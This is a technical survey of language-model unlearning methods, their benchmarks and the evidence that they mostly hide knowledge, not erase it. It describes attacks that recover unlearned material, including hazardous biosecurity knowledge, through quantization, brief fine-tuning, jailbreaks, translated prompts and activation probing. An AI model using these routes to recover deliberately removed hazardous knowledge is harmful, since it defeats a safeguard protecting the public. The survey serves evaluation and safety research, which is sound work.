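# Evidence that most language model unlearning methods only obfuscate knowledge

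## What unlearning is and how it is tested

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses a chosen part of what it learned and keeps the rest. The idea dates to 2015, and for some years researchers pursued it mainly to protect privacy, using models that sort inputs into classes. Since 2023, much of the attention has gone to large language models. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a vast body of text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a fact has no easily identified location among them as it would in a database. To remove a fact, a developer usually has to train the model a little further, in a way meant to undo the learning, and then test whether it worked. From 2023 on, other researchers recovered much of what some models had supposedly forgotten,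 so it is disputed whether these methods erase knowledge or only stop the model from showing it.

### Why developers want a model to lose knowledge

The original motive for unlearning was privacy. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, for instance once they withdraw consent (Ren, Xing and colleagues, in the survey *SoK*, 2025). *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private person who is described in a single Wikipedia article and would rather chatbots did not answer questions about them. Regulators have begun to test such claims, so far without a firm result. Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but a court later overturned the decision (Xu, Du and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, 2026).

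Copyright holders want something slightly different. A novelist may object mainly to a model reproducing pages word for word, whether or not it can also summarise the plot. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of their articles.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) added a motive from AI safety. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that get round the refusal. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model no longer has. Li and colleagues were considering companies that offer a model over the internet without releasing its weights. They suggested that vetted researchers should still have the full model, because much of what helps an attacker in cybersecurity also helps a defender. The target here is a whole field of knowledge, and nobody can list exactly which documents taught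 it to the model.

The obvious remedy is to delete the data and train again, which researchers call exact unlearning. Other methods are judged against it because the retrained model never saw the deleted text. But retraining takes far more computation than approximate methods. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports that the original training of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion weights, took more than 184,000 hours of graphics processor time, or about a week on a thousand processors. The paper's own unlearning run took about one hour on one processor. This comparison dates from 2023 and concerns a small model.

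Deletion requests also keep arriving. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSE* that the GDPR gives a company 30 days to meet each one, which rules out saving up a year's requests for a single retraining. Nearly all research therefore concerns approximate unlearning, which starts from the trained model and tries to get close to the result of retraining with less computation.

### The common objective

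Most methods that retrain the weights share a recipe. The developer collects a forget set, the examples of the knowledge that the model should lose, and a retain set, examples of the knowledge and skill that it should keep. Training then looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

where D_f is the forget set, D_r the retain set, and λ a number that the developer picks.

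The forget loss ℓ_f rewards the model for performing badly, or at least differently, on the forget set. The simplest version, gradient ascent, reverses the sign of the ordinary training loss, so that each step makes the forget text less probable. Other methods base the loss on how far the model's internal activations have moved from their original values, or on how readily the model replies that it does not know. The retain loss ℓ_r rewards the model for behaving as before on everything else. Some developers continue ordinary training on the retain set. Others penalise the model when its next-token probabilities on that set drift from those of the original model.

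The weight λ sets the trade-off between forgetting and utility, which is how well the model still performs on everything it was not meant to forget. With λ at zero, nothing protects utility, and with λ very large, the model barely changes. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027) compared twelve methods on an open model with eight billion parameters, using biosecurity texts as the forget set and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. It tried values of λ between 1 and 5 and ran each method for 125 steps with four examples per batch. This is very little training compared with the training that gave the model the knowledge.

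Both terms in the formula score the model on samples of text, not on what its weights still contain, so weights that hold a fact but block its expression can score as well as weights that have lost it. Exact unlearning has a much stricter standard. Xu and colleagues require the unlearned weights to follow the same statistical distribution as weights from a training run without the forget set, and agreement on a finite list of prompts does not meet that standard. In practice, researchers settle for comparing the unlearned model with a reference model, which is a similar model that never saw the forget data.

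### Removal and suppression

Eldan and Russinovich gave Llama-2-7B the beginning of the sentence "Harry Potter's two best friends are Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger." The model put almost all its probability on "Ron" or "Hermione" as the next word. After their unlearning run, it completed the sentence with a talking cat and a dragon instead.

Unlearning could have either removed the information or suppressed it. If it was removed, it is no longer in the weights, so no attack can extract it. In information-theoretic terms, the weights contain no more information about the two friends than those of a model that never saw the books. If it was suppressed, or obfuscated, it is still in the weights, but the model no longer gives it in answer to ordinary questions. In both cases, the user sees the same answer about the cat and the dragon.

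A wrong answer to a direct question doesn't show whether unlearning has removed knowledge or only obscured it. Fan and colleagues illustrate this with one multiple-choice virology question, which they gave to a model after each of two treatments: negative preference optimization (NPO), a bounded method related to gradient ascent, and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which pushes the activations on forget text towards a random vector. Both treated models switched from the correct option to the same wrong one, so their accuracy on the question was the same. When asked to answer in their own words, the NPO model repeated a meaningless string and the RMU model wrote a muddled sentence that did not answer the question. NPO had also pushed the scores for all four answer letters down to a similar low level, while RMU had kept them closer to the original pattern but changed their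 order. Fan and colleagues present this only as a single example, but it shows that the same wrong letter can come from a reshuffled ranking or from a model that has partly lost the ability to write.

Refusals are no better evidence of unlearning, since a model can learn to say "I don't know" about a person whose details it still holds. Maini and colleagues also worry that a method may change the model's output only for one phrasing and others close to it.

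*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) found much the same thing in the Harry Potter model. On its makers' measure, the model's familiarity with the books was 77% lower than the original's, but it did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia about them. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, also picked out the right answers to easy questions as accurately as it did in the original, so at least part of the knowledge had survived.

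Whether suppression is enough depends on the purpose of unlearning. Ren and colleagues think that deletion law may require removal, but that suppression may suffice for a developer who wants to keep harmful knowledge out of a model's answers. The second view is in tension with Li and colleagues' safety case for unlearning, which depends on the harmful knowledge being gone even if the model is jailbroken.

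### The benchmarks

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), by Li and colleagues, is a set of several thousand four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge close to hazardous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive material. Random guessing gets 25% right, so an unlearning method succeeds if it lowers accuracy to about that level while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stays about the same. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still evaluates its new method this way.

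TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Researchers fine-tune (briefly train) a model on all of them, make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors, and compare it with a reference model that learned only the rest. The score, called forget quality, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large between the two models' answer statistics if there were no real difference. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), which introduced NPO, counts anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, though failing to detect a difference does not show that there is none.

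MUSE applies six criteria to two bodies of text, BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. After unlearning, the model should not repeat the text verbatim, answer questions about it, or reveal that it was trained on it. It should also keep its general ability and handle large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests. A model can fail the privacy criterion by assigning the text an abnormally low or high probability, because either reveals that it was trained on the text.

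The Harry Potter test, from Eldan and Russinovich, is the oldest of the four. The model completes 300 prompts, and GPT-4 grades how much knowledge of the books the completions show. *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) reused 250 of the prompts for an attack. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the grading makes the method look more effective than it is, since a completion gets a high grade only if it uses the names and terms that the unlearning run taught the model to avoid.

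TOFU and MUSE first train the model on the material it will later unlearn, so producing a reference model takes little compute. Fan and colleagues found that this extra training substantially lowered the model's ability to follow instructions before any unlearning had begun. WMDP tests knowledge from the model's original training, which is closer to the real problem, but a WMDP study usually has no reference model and instead compares the model's accuracy with the 25% expected from random guessing.

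### The attacks

As first designed, all these tests mostly use plainly worded questions. An attacker can try other approaches, depending on their access to the model.

Input-space attacks change only the prompt, which is all that an ordinary chatbot user can change. They include asking in another language, adding related text as context, jailbreaks, and strings of characters that a search algorithm has tuned to draw out the answer.

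Attackers who have a copy of the weights can also use the model's activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and answer. They can read the activations with a probe, or perturb them until the model gives the suppressed answer. Changing activations or weights is called tampering. Some perturbations are flexible enough to make a model produce text it never learned, so an answer obtained this way may come from the attack rather than from the model's knowledge.

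Pruning and quantization alter the weights without further training. Pruning deletes some of them, and quantization stores them at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Neither requires the forget set, and people routinely quantize models for reasons unrelated to attacking them. Fan and colleagues measured how well an NPO-treated model could still answer questions about the Harry Potter books. It scored about 2 at full precision and at 8 bits, but about 30 at 4 bits. The unlearning held up on WMDP, where accuracy stayed at 28% at every precision they tested.

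Fine-tuning gives an attacker the most freedom. A relearning attack briefly trains the unlearned model on forget data or related data. Benign fine-tuning uses unrelated data, to test what may happen when a customer adapts the model without trying to recover the knowledge. Fan and colleagues found that 100 steps on forget data recovered more of the unlearned knowledge than 250 steps on unrelated tasks, such as school mathematics problems. An attacker does not always need access to the weights, because some companies let customers fine-tune models that stay on the company's servers.

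A claim that unlearning removed knowledge from a model implies that no attack can recover it. A single attack that recovers the knowledge without teaching it to the model therefore refutes the claim. A failed attack shows only that this attack did not work with the number of examples and training steps used.

To compare attacks on different methods, one can ask how much of the lost accuracy came back. The recovered share is the accuracy that an attack regains, divided by the accuracy that unlearning had taken away:

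$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{A_{\text{attacked}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly before unlearning, 30% after it, and 60% after an attack. Unlearning lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points and the attack restored 30 of them, so the recovered share is 30/40, or 75%.

The share should be read alongside the raw scores. If unlearning had lowered the model's accuracy only to 50%, the same final accuracy of 60% would give a share of 10/20, or 50%, and the weaker method would look more robust. When unlearning lowers accuracy by only a few points, the denominator is so small that chance can change the share widely. The share can also exceed 100% if a relearning attack leaves the model more accurate on the subject than it was before unlearning.

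## Gradient ascent and preference losses

The simplest unlearning methods, such as gradient ascent, gradient difference (GradDiff), NPO and SimNPO, lower the probability that the model assigns to the forget text. They differ mainly in how strongly they lower it and when they ease off. Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent and its variants as methods intended to remove knowledge, because they change the weights and try to reverse the training that taught it. Since 2024, though, most of the evidence has pointed to suppression, which a change to the weights can undo with little compute, or to damage that leaves the model unable to write sensibly about the topic.

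### Gradient ascent and GradDiff

Written as a loss to minimise, gradient ascent is the average log-probability of the forget text:

$$L_{GA}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the text y after the prompt x. Gradient ascent raises the ordinary training loss on y in the hope of reversing the steps by which the model learned it. This reversal is only approximate, because the original steps started from different weights and were mixed with steps on the rest of the training data.

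This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability nears zero. Training can therefore always reduce the loss by making improbable text even less probable. *Negative Preference Optimization* shows that in a simple classifier, the gradient for an example stays about as large as the input even after the classifier has stopped predicting the unwanted label, so each further step moves the model by roughly the same amount. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, this led to what the paper calls catastrophic collapse. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then fell steeply. With 5% or 10%, it never reached the 0.05 threshold, and utility dropped quickly to zero. Stopping early helps, but the right moment varied from case to case with no visible pattern.

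GradDiff adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{GD}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

Some papers use the same name when the retain term is instead a penalty on drift from the original model, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Either way, the forget term has no lower bound, and the two terms often push the weights in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues describe a fix that scales the two gradients to equal length before combining them, so that neither dominates.

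### The NPO loss and its gradient

NPO adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of training a model on pairs of answers so that it comes to favour the one people preferred over the one they rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected half of the pair and puts the forget text there. Let r be the forget text's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, before unlearning. The loss is

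$$L_{NPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses. As r approaches zero the loss approaches zero too, which gives it the floor that gradient ascent lacks.

The gradient shows how the floor changes training. For one example, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^\beta\right) = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta r^{\beta-1}}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta r = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\cdot\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{r}$$

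The last factor, ∇r/r, equals ∇ log r. The original model's probability in the denominator of r is a constant, so ∇ log r equals ∇ log π_θ(y|x), which is the gradient-ascent gradient. Hence

$$\nabla_\theta L_{NPO} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

For any single passage, NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent but scales the push by a weight. With β = 0.1, the weight is 1 at the start, when r = 1, so NPO does exactly what gradient ascent does. When r has fallen to e⁻¹⁰, r^β is about 0.37 and the weight is 0.54. At r = e⁻⁵⁰, r^β is about 0.0067 and the weight is 0.013. A larger β reduces the weight sooner, and with β = 1 it already reaches 0.013 at r = e⁻⁵. As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for any r, and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

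The ratio r compares the probabilities of whole passages, each a product of many token probabilities, so even a ratio of e⁻⁵⁰ can reflect a modest drop per token. For a passage of 100 tokens, it means that each token has kept, on average, about 61% of its original probability. The drop can also be concentrated in a few tokens, leaving the others unchanged. So training nearly stops once the passage as a whole has become unlikely. The output looks forgotten at that point, but training does little more to remove whatever remains in the weights.

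*Negative Preference Optimization* (NPO) proves that, in logistic regression on largely unrelated forget examples, the distance from the starting weights grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent but only logarithmically under NPO. On the TOFU benchmark in 2024, NPO with a retain loss was the only method in the paper that forgot 10% of the fictitious authors with a forget quality above 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility. With the two loss terms reweighted, its forget quality also exceeded 0.05 when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors.

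In the same paper, increasing the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 2 unexpectedly improved forget quality as well as utility. The paper conjectures that the retain loss preserves sentence templates while the NPO term changes the facts that fill them. That would produce fluent sentences about a forgotten author with the wrong details, much like those a reference model would make up. This behaviour scores well on TOFU whether or not the correct details remain in the weights.

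### SimNPO

In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) pointed out that NPO's comparison with the original model is a weakness. Every passage starts at r = 1, so the weights cluster around 1 in the first epoch (one pass through the forget set). During that epoch, NPO behaves like gradient ascent and loses more utility than necessary. The comparison also ignores how hard each passage is to forget. NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the longer half of the passages in a TOFU forget set, 0.58 on the shorter half, and close to zero on strongly memorised passages.

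Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model and uses the passage's length instead. With its optional margin parameter set to zero, the loss is

$$L_{SimNPO}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the passage. The quantity π^(1/|y|) is the geometric average of the token probabilities, so the brake now responds to how likely a typical token still is. The gradient is again that of gradient ascent times a weight, this time

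$$\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}$$

The factor 1/|y| gives more weight to short passages. As β approaches zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each passage's gradient divided by its length.

The table shows results from *Simplicity Prevails*. The TOFU columns give averages over five runs of forgetting 5% of the authors. The last column shows how well the model still answered questions about the retain set after unlearning the Harry Potter novels in MUSE. NPO and SimNPO include a retain loss.

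| Model | TOFU forget quality | TOFU utility | MUSE books, retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.62 | 67.0 |
| Reference | 1.00 | 0.62 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 48.3 |

The difference between 0.79 and 0.99 matters little because both are far above the 0.05 threshold. SimNPO's advantage in retained knowledge on the books is more informative. However, SimNPO did not forget the MUSE news articles completely. Before any attack, the SimNPO model scored 44.8 on questions about the forget set, compared with 33.3 for the reference model.

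### Why output losses tend to suppress

The forget terms of all four losses depend only on the probabilities the model assigns to the forget text after its prompts, so blocking access to a fact satisfies them as well as removing it from the weights does. Whether training removes the fact therefore depends on which of the many sets of weights that satisfy these terms it reaches first.

Unlearning starts from the original model and tends to stay close to it. The weights that store one fact also support other facts and general language ability, so the retain term penalizes broad edits more than small ones that switch off a particular output. Developers also choose low learning rates (step sizes) to protect utility. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares peak learning rates of 0.00001 for MUSE and between 0.0000005 and 0.00001 for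 TOFU with the 0.0003 that Meta used to train the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, which is thirty times the highest of the unlearning rates. With NPO, the weight on the forgetting gradient also vanishes once the model gives the unwanted text a low probability, so that gradient stops changing the model.

A model fine-tuned to imitate a reference model's outputs still relearns the forgotten material quickly, so even a very close match in outputs does not show that the knowledge is gone. These results establish only a tendency to hide knowledge rather than remove it. Enough gradient ascent without a retain term will eventually destroy a stored fact along with everything else, so researchers have to look inside the trained models to see whether knowledge is typically hidden or destroyed.

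### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

*Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hong, Zou et al., 2024) did this for two open models with seven billion weights each, Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which earlier interpretability research identified as the main store of facts. The first half of the MLP compares the incoming activations with a set of learned patterns and produces a coefficient for each pattern. The second half holds a value vector for each pattern, and the MLP's output is the sum of these vectors weighted by their coefficients. In this picture, the value vectors hold the knowledge and the coefficients determine how much of it the model retrieves.

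Unlearning could therefore work by changing the value vectors, the coefficients or the attention outputs. To find out which, the researchers took ten familiar concepts per model, among them Harry Potter, Star Wars, eBay and diabetes. They unlearned each one with DPO or GradDiff, using passages from RedPajama, a replica of Llama's training data, and Dolma, the data on which OLMo trained. Then they put the original model's version of one component back into the unlearned model, five consecutive layers at a time, and recorded how closely the output returned to the original. Their score compares next-token scores over 30 generated tokens on ten questions per concept:

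$$\text{recovery score} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the restored model}}{\text{squared error of the unlearned model}}$$

Both errors measure distance from the original model, so 1 means a full return and 0 means that the restoration did nothing.

Restoring the value vectors gave scores below 0.001 in every layer of both models, while restoring the MLP coefficients in the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or above. Restoring attention outputs gave scores above 0.3 from the middle layers onward and above 0.4 in the deepest ones, partly because it also changes the coefficients in later layers. Restoring attention and coefficients together raised the peak above 0.9. When Hong and colleagues held everything else fixed, attention alone reached only about 0.08 on Llama and 0.2 on OLMo, while the coefficients in the last three layers still gave 0.8 or more. Fine-tuning had mostly changed how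 the model reads out its knowledge in the last few layers and had barely changed the value vectors, where the knowledge is presumed to be stored.

The high scores are weaker evidence than they seem. *TULIP* (2026), which proposes unlearning at layers chosen separately for each input, warns that experiments of this kind, known as activation patching, usually do not control for whether the receiving model has already learned the fact. In its own experiments, a model that had never learned a fact produced it just as well as one that had, provided that the inserted activations came from late enough layers of a model that had learned it. Hong and colleagues restored coefficients from the last layers of the original model, so those coefficients may have already contained much of the answer. This objection does not apply to the value-vector result, because there the researchers restored weights,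 not activations computed for the question. However, that result assumes that facts are stored mainly in the value vectors, and it covers only two unlearning methods.

*TULIP* also gives reason to think these methods change the wrong part of the model. If a model that never saw the data has the same readout as one that did, real forgetting should leave the readout alone and remove the earlier steps in which the model forms the answer. Hong and colleagues found the change at the readout end instead. Consistent with this, they found that under DPO, NPO, NPO with a KL term and GradDiff, answers to questions about the target concept drifted further from the original answers with each epoch, and so did answers to 50 unrelated questions.

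### Quantization

If unlearning moves the weights only a little, rounding them coarsely may undo it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with ordinary quantization. Simple N-bit quantization divides the largest absolute weight in a block by 2^(N−1) to get a step size, then rounds every weight to the nearest multiple of the step. If the largest weight is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. A weight of 3 that unlearning has moved to 9 rounds to 0 at 4 bits, as it would have without unlearning. At 8 bits the two values stay distinct, at about 3.1 and 9.4. When most changes are small compared with the step, the quantized unlearned model is nearly the same as the quantized original and retains the same knowledge.

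They applied gradient ascent and NPO to the MUSE models, each alone and with one of two retain terms, and then quantized the resulting models. At full precision, the models trained with a retain term kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and this rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization. The table shows results for the Harry Potter books, including the model's word-for-word recall of the forget text and its knowledge of the retain set.

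| Model | Recall of forget text, full precision | Recall, 4 bits | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Reference | 14.3 | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent, retain training | 0.0 | 17.9 | 44.2 | 51.9 |
| Gradient ascent, KL term | 13.0 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
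| NPO alone | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 17.8 |
| NPO, retain training | 0.4 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |
| NPO, KL term | 12.4 | 70.9 | 35.1 | 50.4 |

Rounding normally lowers a model's score on retained knowledge, and the original model's falls by 16 points. Yet several unlearned models score higher after rounding, and all four models with a retain term end up close to the quantized original's 50.5. Rounding undid the collateral damage along with the forgetting, as one would expect if it returned the weights to where they had been. At 8 bits, every method's recall on the books stayed within a point of its full-precision figure. On the news articles, two more elaborate 4-bit techniques, which tune the rounding on general text, did no better than simple rounding.

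Quantization is an unusually clean attack because it uses no data and so cannot teach the model anything. Any text that comes back must already have been in the weights. How much came back depends on the measure. On questions about the novels, rather than word-for-word recall, the quantized models with a retain term scored between 32 and 35, not far above the 28.9 of a reference model that had never seen them. The evidence is clearer for the news articles, where the same models scored between 50 and 54 on questions, against 36 for the quantized reference model.

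As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues proposed using larger learning rates and updating only the parts of the model with the largest forget-set gradients. With this change, NPO with retain training went from 66.0 to 0.0 on recall of the books at 4 bits, and from 53.2 to 43.2 on retained knowledge. Gradient ascent with retain training also resisted recovery at 4 bits, but at full precision the model's score fell from 35.1 to 0.2 on a truthfulness test and from 6.7 to zero on trivia questions. They report that the method is very sensitive to its settings.

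The weakness also appears in methods newer than those of early 2024. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) repeated the 4-bit test on MUSE with SimNPO included, and all four of SimNPO's forget scores rose, one of them from 0 to 71. Plain gradient ascent's scores again all stayed at zero, while the forget scores of RMU, which works on internal activations, fell.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, used twelve methods to unlearn the hazardous biology knowledge tested by WMDP, then quantized the models. Quantization had little effect on unlearning by the methods that lower output probabilities, which they call divergence-driven. One of these is NPO, although 4-bit quantization reversed its unlearning of the Harry Potter books in the same study. They conclude that the removal of knowledge survives quantization better than the removal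 of particular texts.

Zhang and colleagues' account suggests that rounding undid the unlearning on the MUSE books but not on WMDP because NPO changed the weights less on the books. There it barely disturbed the model, which still scored 55 on retained knowledge in Fan and colleagues' run. On WMDP, the NPO model scored only 46% on the general exam MMLU, while the RMU model scored 60%. The NPO model also scored 46% at 8 and 4 bits, and neither the hazardous knowledge nor the lost general ability returned, so the weights had probably moved too far for rounding to bring them back. The learning rates fit this explanation, since the WMDP runs tried rates up to five times MUSE's peak. The kind of knowledge may also matter, since MUSE tests recall of text learned shortly before unlearning and WMDP tests knowledge from the original training. No experiment here separates the size of the weight change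 from the kind of knowledge, so the explanation remains an inference from the two sets of scores.

Quantization can also make unlearning look better than it is. When Fan and colleagues quantized a model to 4 bits after RMU unlearning on the books, its score on forget-set questions fell from 24 to 8, but its score on retained knowledge also fell from 60 to 26. They therefore recommend reading any result after quantization alongside the model's remaining utility.

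### Over-forgetting

The NPO model that held up on WMDP was also damaged. It answered the virology question with gibberish, which Fan and colleagues traced to its next-token scores. Meaningless tokens had displaced the answer letters among the leading candidates, and they scored higher than the top candidates of the original or the RMU model. Fan and colleagues call this over-forgetting. A model in that state fails a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge because it can no longer produce sensible answers, and it would fail a test on cookery for the same reason if the damage spread that far.

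Averaged over three multiple-choice exams, NPO's utility was similar to RMU's, but it was much lower on tasks where the model had to write, such as following detailed instructions or solving school math problems. GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO withstood jailbreaks better than the methods that disrupt internal activations, but Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because their reduced ability to generate text hinders them from revealing what they know. If so, their resistance is not evidence that the knowledge was removed. Gradient ascent alone is the extreme case. It was the only method in Zhang and colleagues' tests that quantization did not affect at all, but its utility was zero both before and after quantization.

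*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) proposes distinguishing this state from suppression by comparing activations before and after unlearning. One of its measures, centered kernel alignment, scores their similarity from 0 to 1. Values near 1 indicate that the model's internal geometry is largely intact and the forgetting is reversible, while values that stay low across layers indicate damage that further training will not easily repair. Low similarity shows that the model's activations have changed broadly, but not that a particular fact has been cleanly removed.

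Benchmarks differ in whether they detect over-forgetting. TOFU's forget quality compares the unlearned model with a reference model that still writes normally, so gibberish lowers the score. This is why gradient ascent's forget quality collapses along with its utility. On WMDP, a model that has lost the ability to answer scores about 25%, the same as one that has lost only the hazardous knowledge. Fan and colleagues tallied earlier tests of the twelve methods and found none that used free-form questions about the hazardous knowledge the methods were supposed to remove.

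## Training on substitute answers and refusals

Gradient ascent and NPO make the model less likely to produce the forget text without specifying what it should write instead, which is one reason they can leave it producing gibberish. Other methods train the model to give a replacement, which may be a plausible wrong continuation, a refusal, or what a less knowledgeable writer would have written. Models trained this way usually stay fluent, but researchers have often recovered the knowledge by changing only the prompt.

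### The Harry Potter model

Eldan and Russinovich estimated what a model not trained on the Harry Potter books would predict at each position, and trained towards that estimate, which they call the generic prediction. They had two reasons for not simply reversing the training loss on the books. Most words in a novel follow from ordinary English, so penalising "Harry" after "My name is" would damage the model's grasp of that phrase. And lowering the probability of "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend would lead the model to answer "Hermione" instead.

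The estimate combines two tricks. The first is to train the model further on the books, which gives a "reinforced" model. Any token whose score rises in the reinforced model probably belongs to Harry Potter and not to English in general. The second is to have GPT-4 list names and expressions peculiar to the books, about 1,500 in all, with bland equivalents such as "Skyball" for Quidditch. Eldan and Russinovich put the equivalents into the text and ran the original model on the result. The combined scores are

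$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\left(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}\right)$$

where v_translated holds the original model's next-token scores on the altered text and v_reinforced the reinforced model's scores on the real text. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero, so only tokens that the reinforced model favours lose score, and α, set to 5, controls how much. The highest-scoring token becomes the training label. The model then reads the real text, names included, and learns to predict the bland label. About 150 steps were enough.

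The 2023 paper claimed that this "effectively" erased the model's ability to recall Harry Potter content. It measured the model's familiarity with the books in two ways. GPT-4 graded the 300 completions, counting details unique to the books five times as much as generic wizardry, and the researchers added up the probability that the model gave to book-specific next words on 30 prompts. Over 120 training steps, the first score fell from 0.290 to 0.007 and the second from 0.244 to 0.006. The model's general performance fell slightly, for instance from 57.7% to 55.7% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

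Eldan and Russinovich are more cautious in the body of the paper than in its abstract. They found GPT-4 an inaccurate grader and checked the final completions by hand. They reported some leaks, such as the model still listing Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They compared verifying unlearning to jailbreaking, said that their tests might miss more adversarial ways of extracting information, and released the model so that others could attack it.

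### The eight tests

Lynch and colleagues took up the invitation in February 2024. They measured a 77% drop in familiarity using a later version of GPT-4 as the grader, whereas the 2023 figures imply a 98% drop. Four of their eight tests were attempts to raise the familiarity score. The other four covered trivia, activations, a simpler alternative and side effects.

| Test | Result for the Harry Potter model |
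|---|---|
| Prompts translated into Spanish and Russian | Still less familiar than the original; passed, with a caveat |
| Two jailbreak prompts | Modest rise in familiarity |
| Opening lines of the first book, or plot summaries, in the prompt | Rise in familiarity |
| Brief fine-tuning on excerpts | Close to the original's untouched score after 8,000 sentences |
| Trivia questions | Slightly better than the original on short answers, slightly worse on two-choice questions |
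| Probes of activations | As accurate as in the original on easy questions, a little less on hard ones |
| Comparison with telling the original model to feign ignorance | Passed: the instruction lowered familiarity by less |
| Knowledge of related subjects | Lost familiarity with English mythology and the making of the films |

So the model passed two tests. It also stayed less familiar with Harry Potter than the original in all of the first four, which Lynch and colleagues count as a sign that the unlearning generalised. The language test is the weaker evidence of the two passes, because the original Llama-2 also did badly in Spanish and Russian, which left little to recover. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that questions in Russian made the same unlearned model produce Harry Potter facts very easily. Both findings can be right because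 the tasks differed. The Russian questions asked directly who a character was, and the answers were like the first sentence of an encyclopedia entry, whereas Lynch and colleagues had the model continue translated passages.

Trivia questions gave the strongest evidence against the original claim. A two-choice question needs only the letter A or B, so the model can answer without writing the words it was trained to avoid. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) later reported a similar result with four choices. The original model scored 66.4% and the unlearned one 58.6%, against 25% for guessing, so the method removed less than a fifth of the model's lead over chance. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) reported that perturbing the vectors that represent the input made the model once again name Ron and Hermione as Harry's friends.

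### Training the model to refuse

A simpler substitute is "I don't know". In the version that Fan and colleagues take as representative, the developer pairs each forget question x with a stock refusal y and trains on the pair in the ordinary way:

$$L_{IDK}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f,\;y\in D_{IDK}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right]$$

The loss for training on substitute answers or refusals cannot fall below zero, so it avoids the collapse that gradient ascent causes. But it doesn't include the correct answer, so a model can bring it close to zero by learning to recognise the topic and open its reply with a refusal, even if it still knows the answer.

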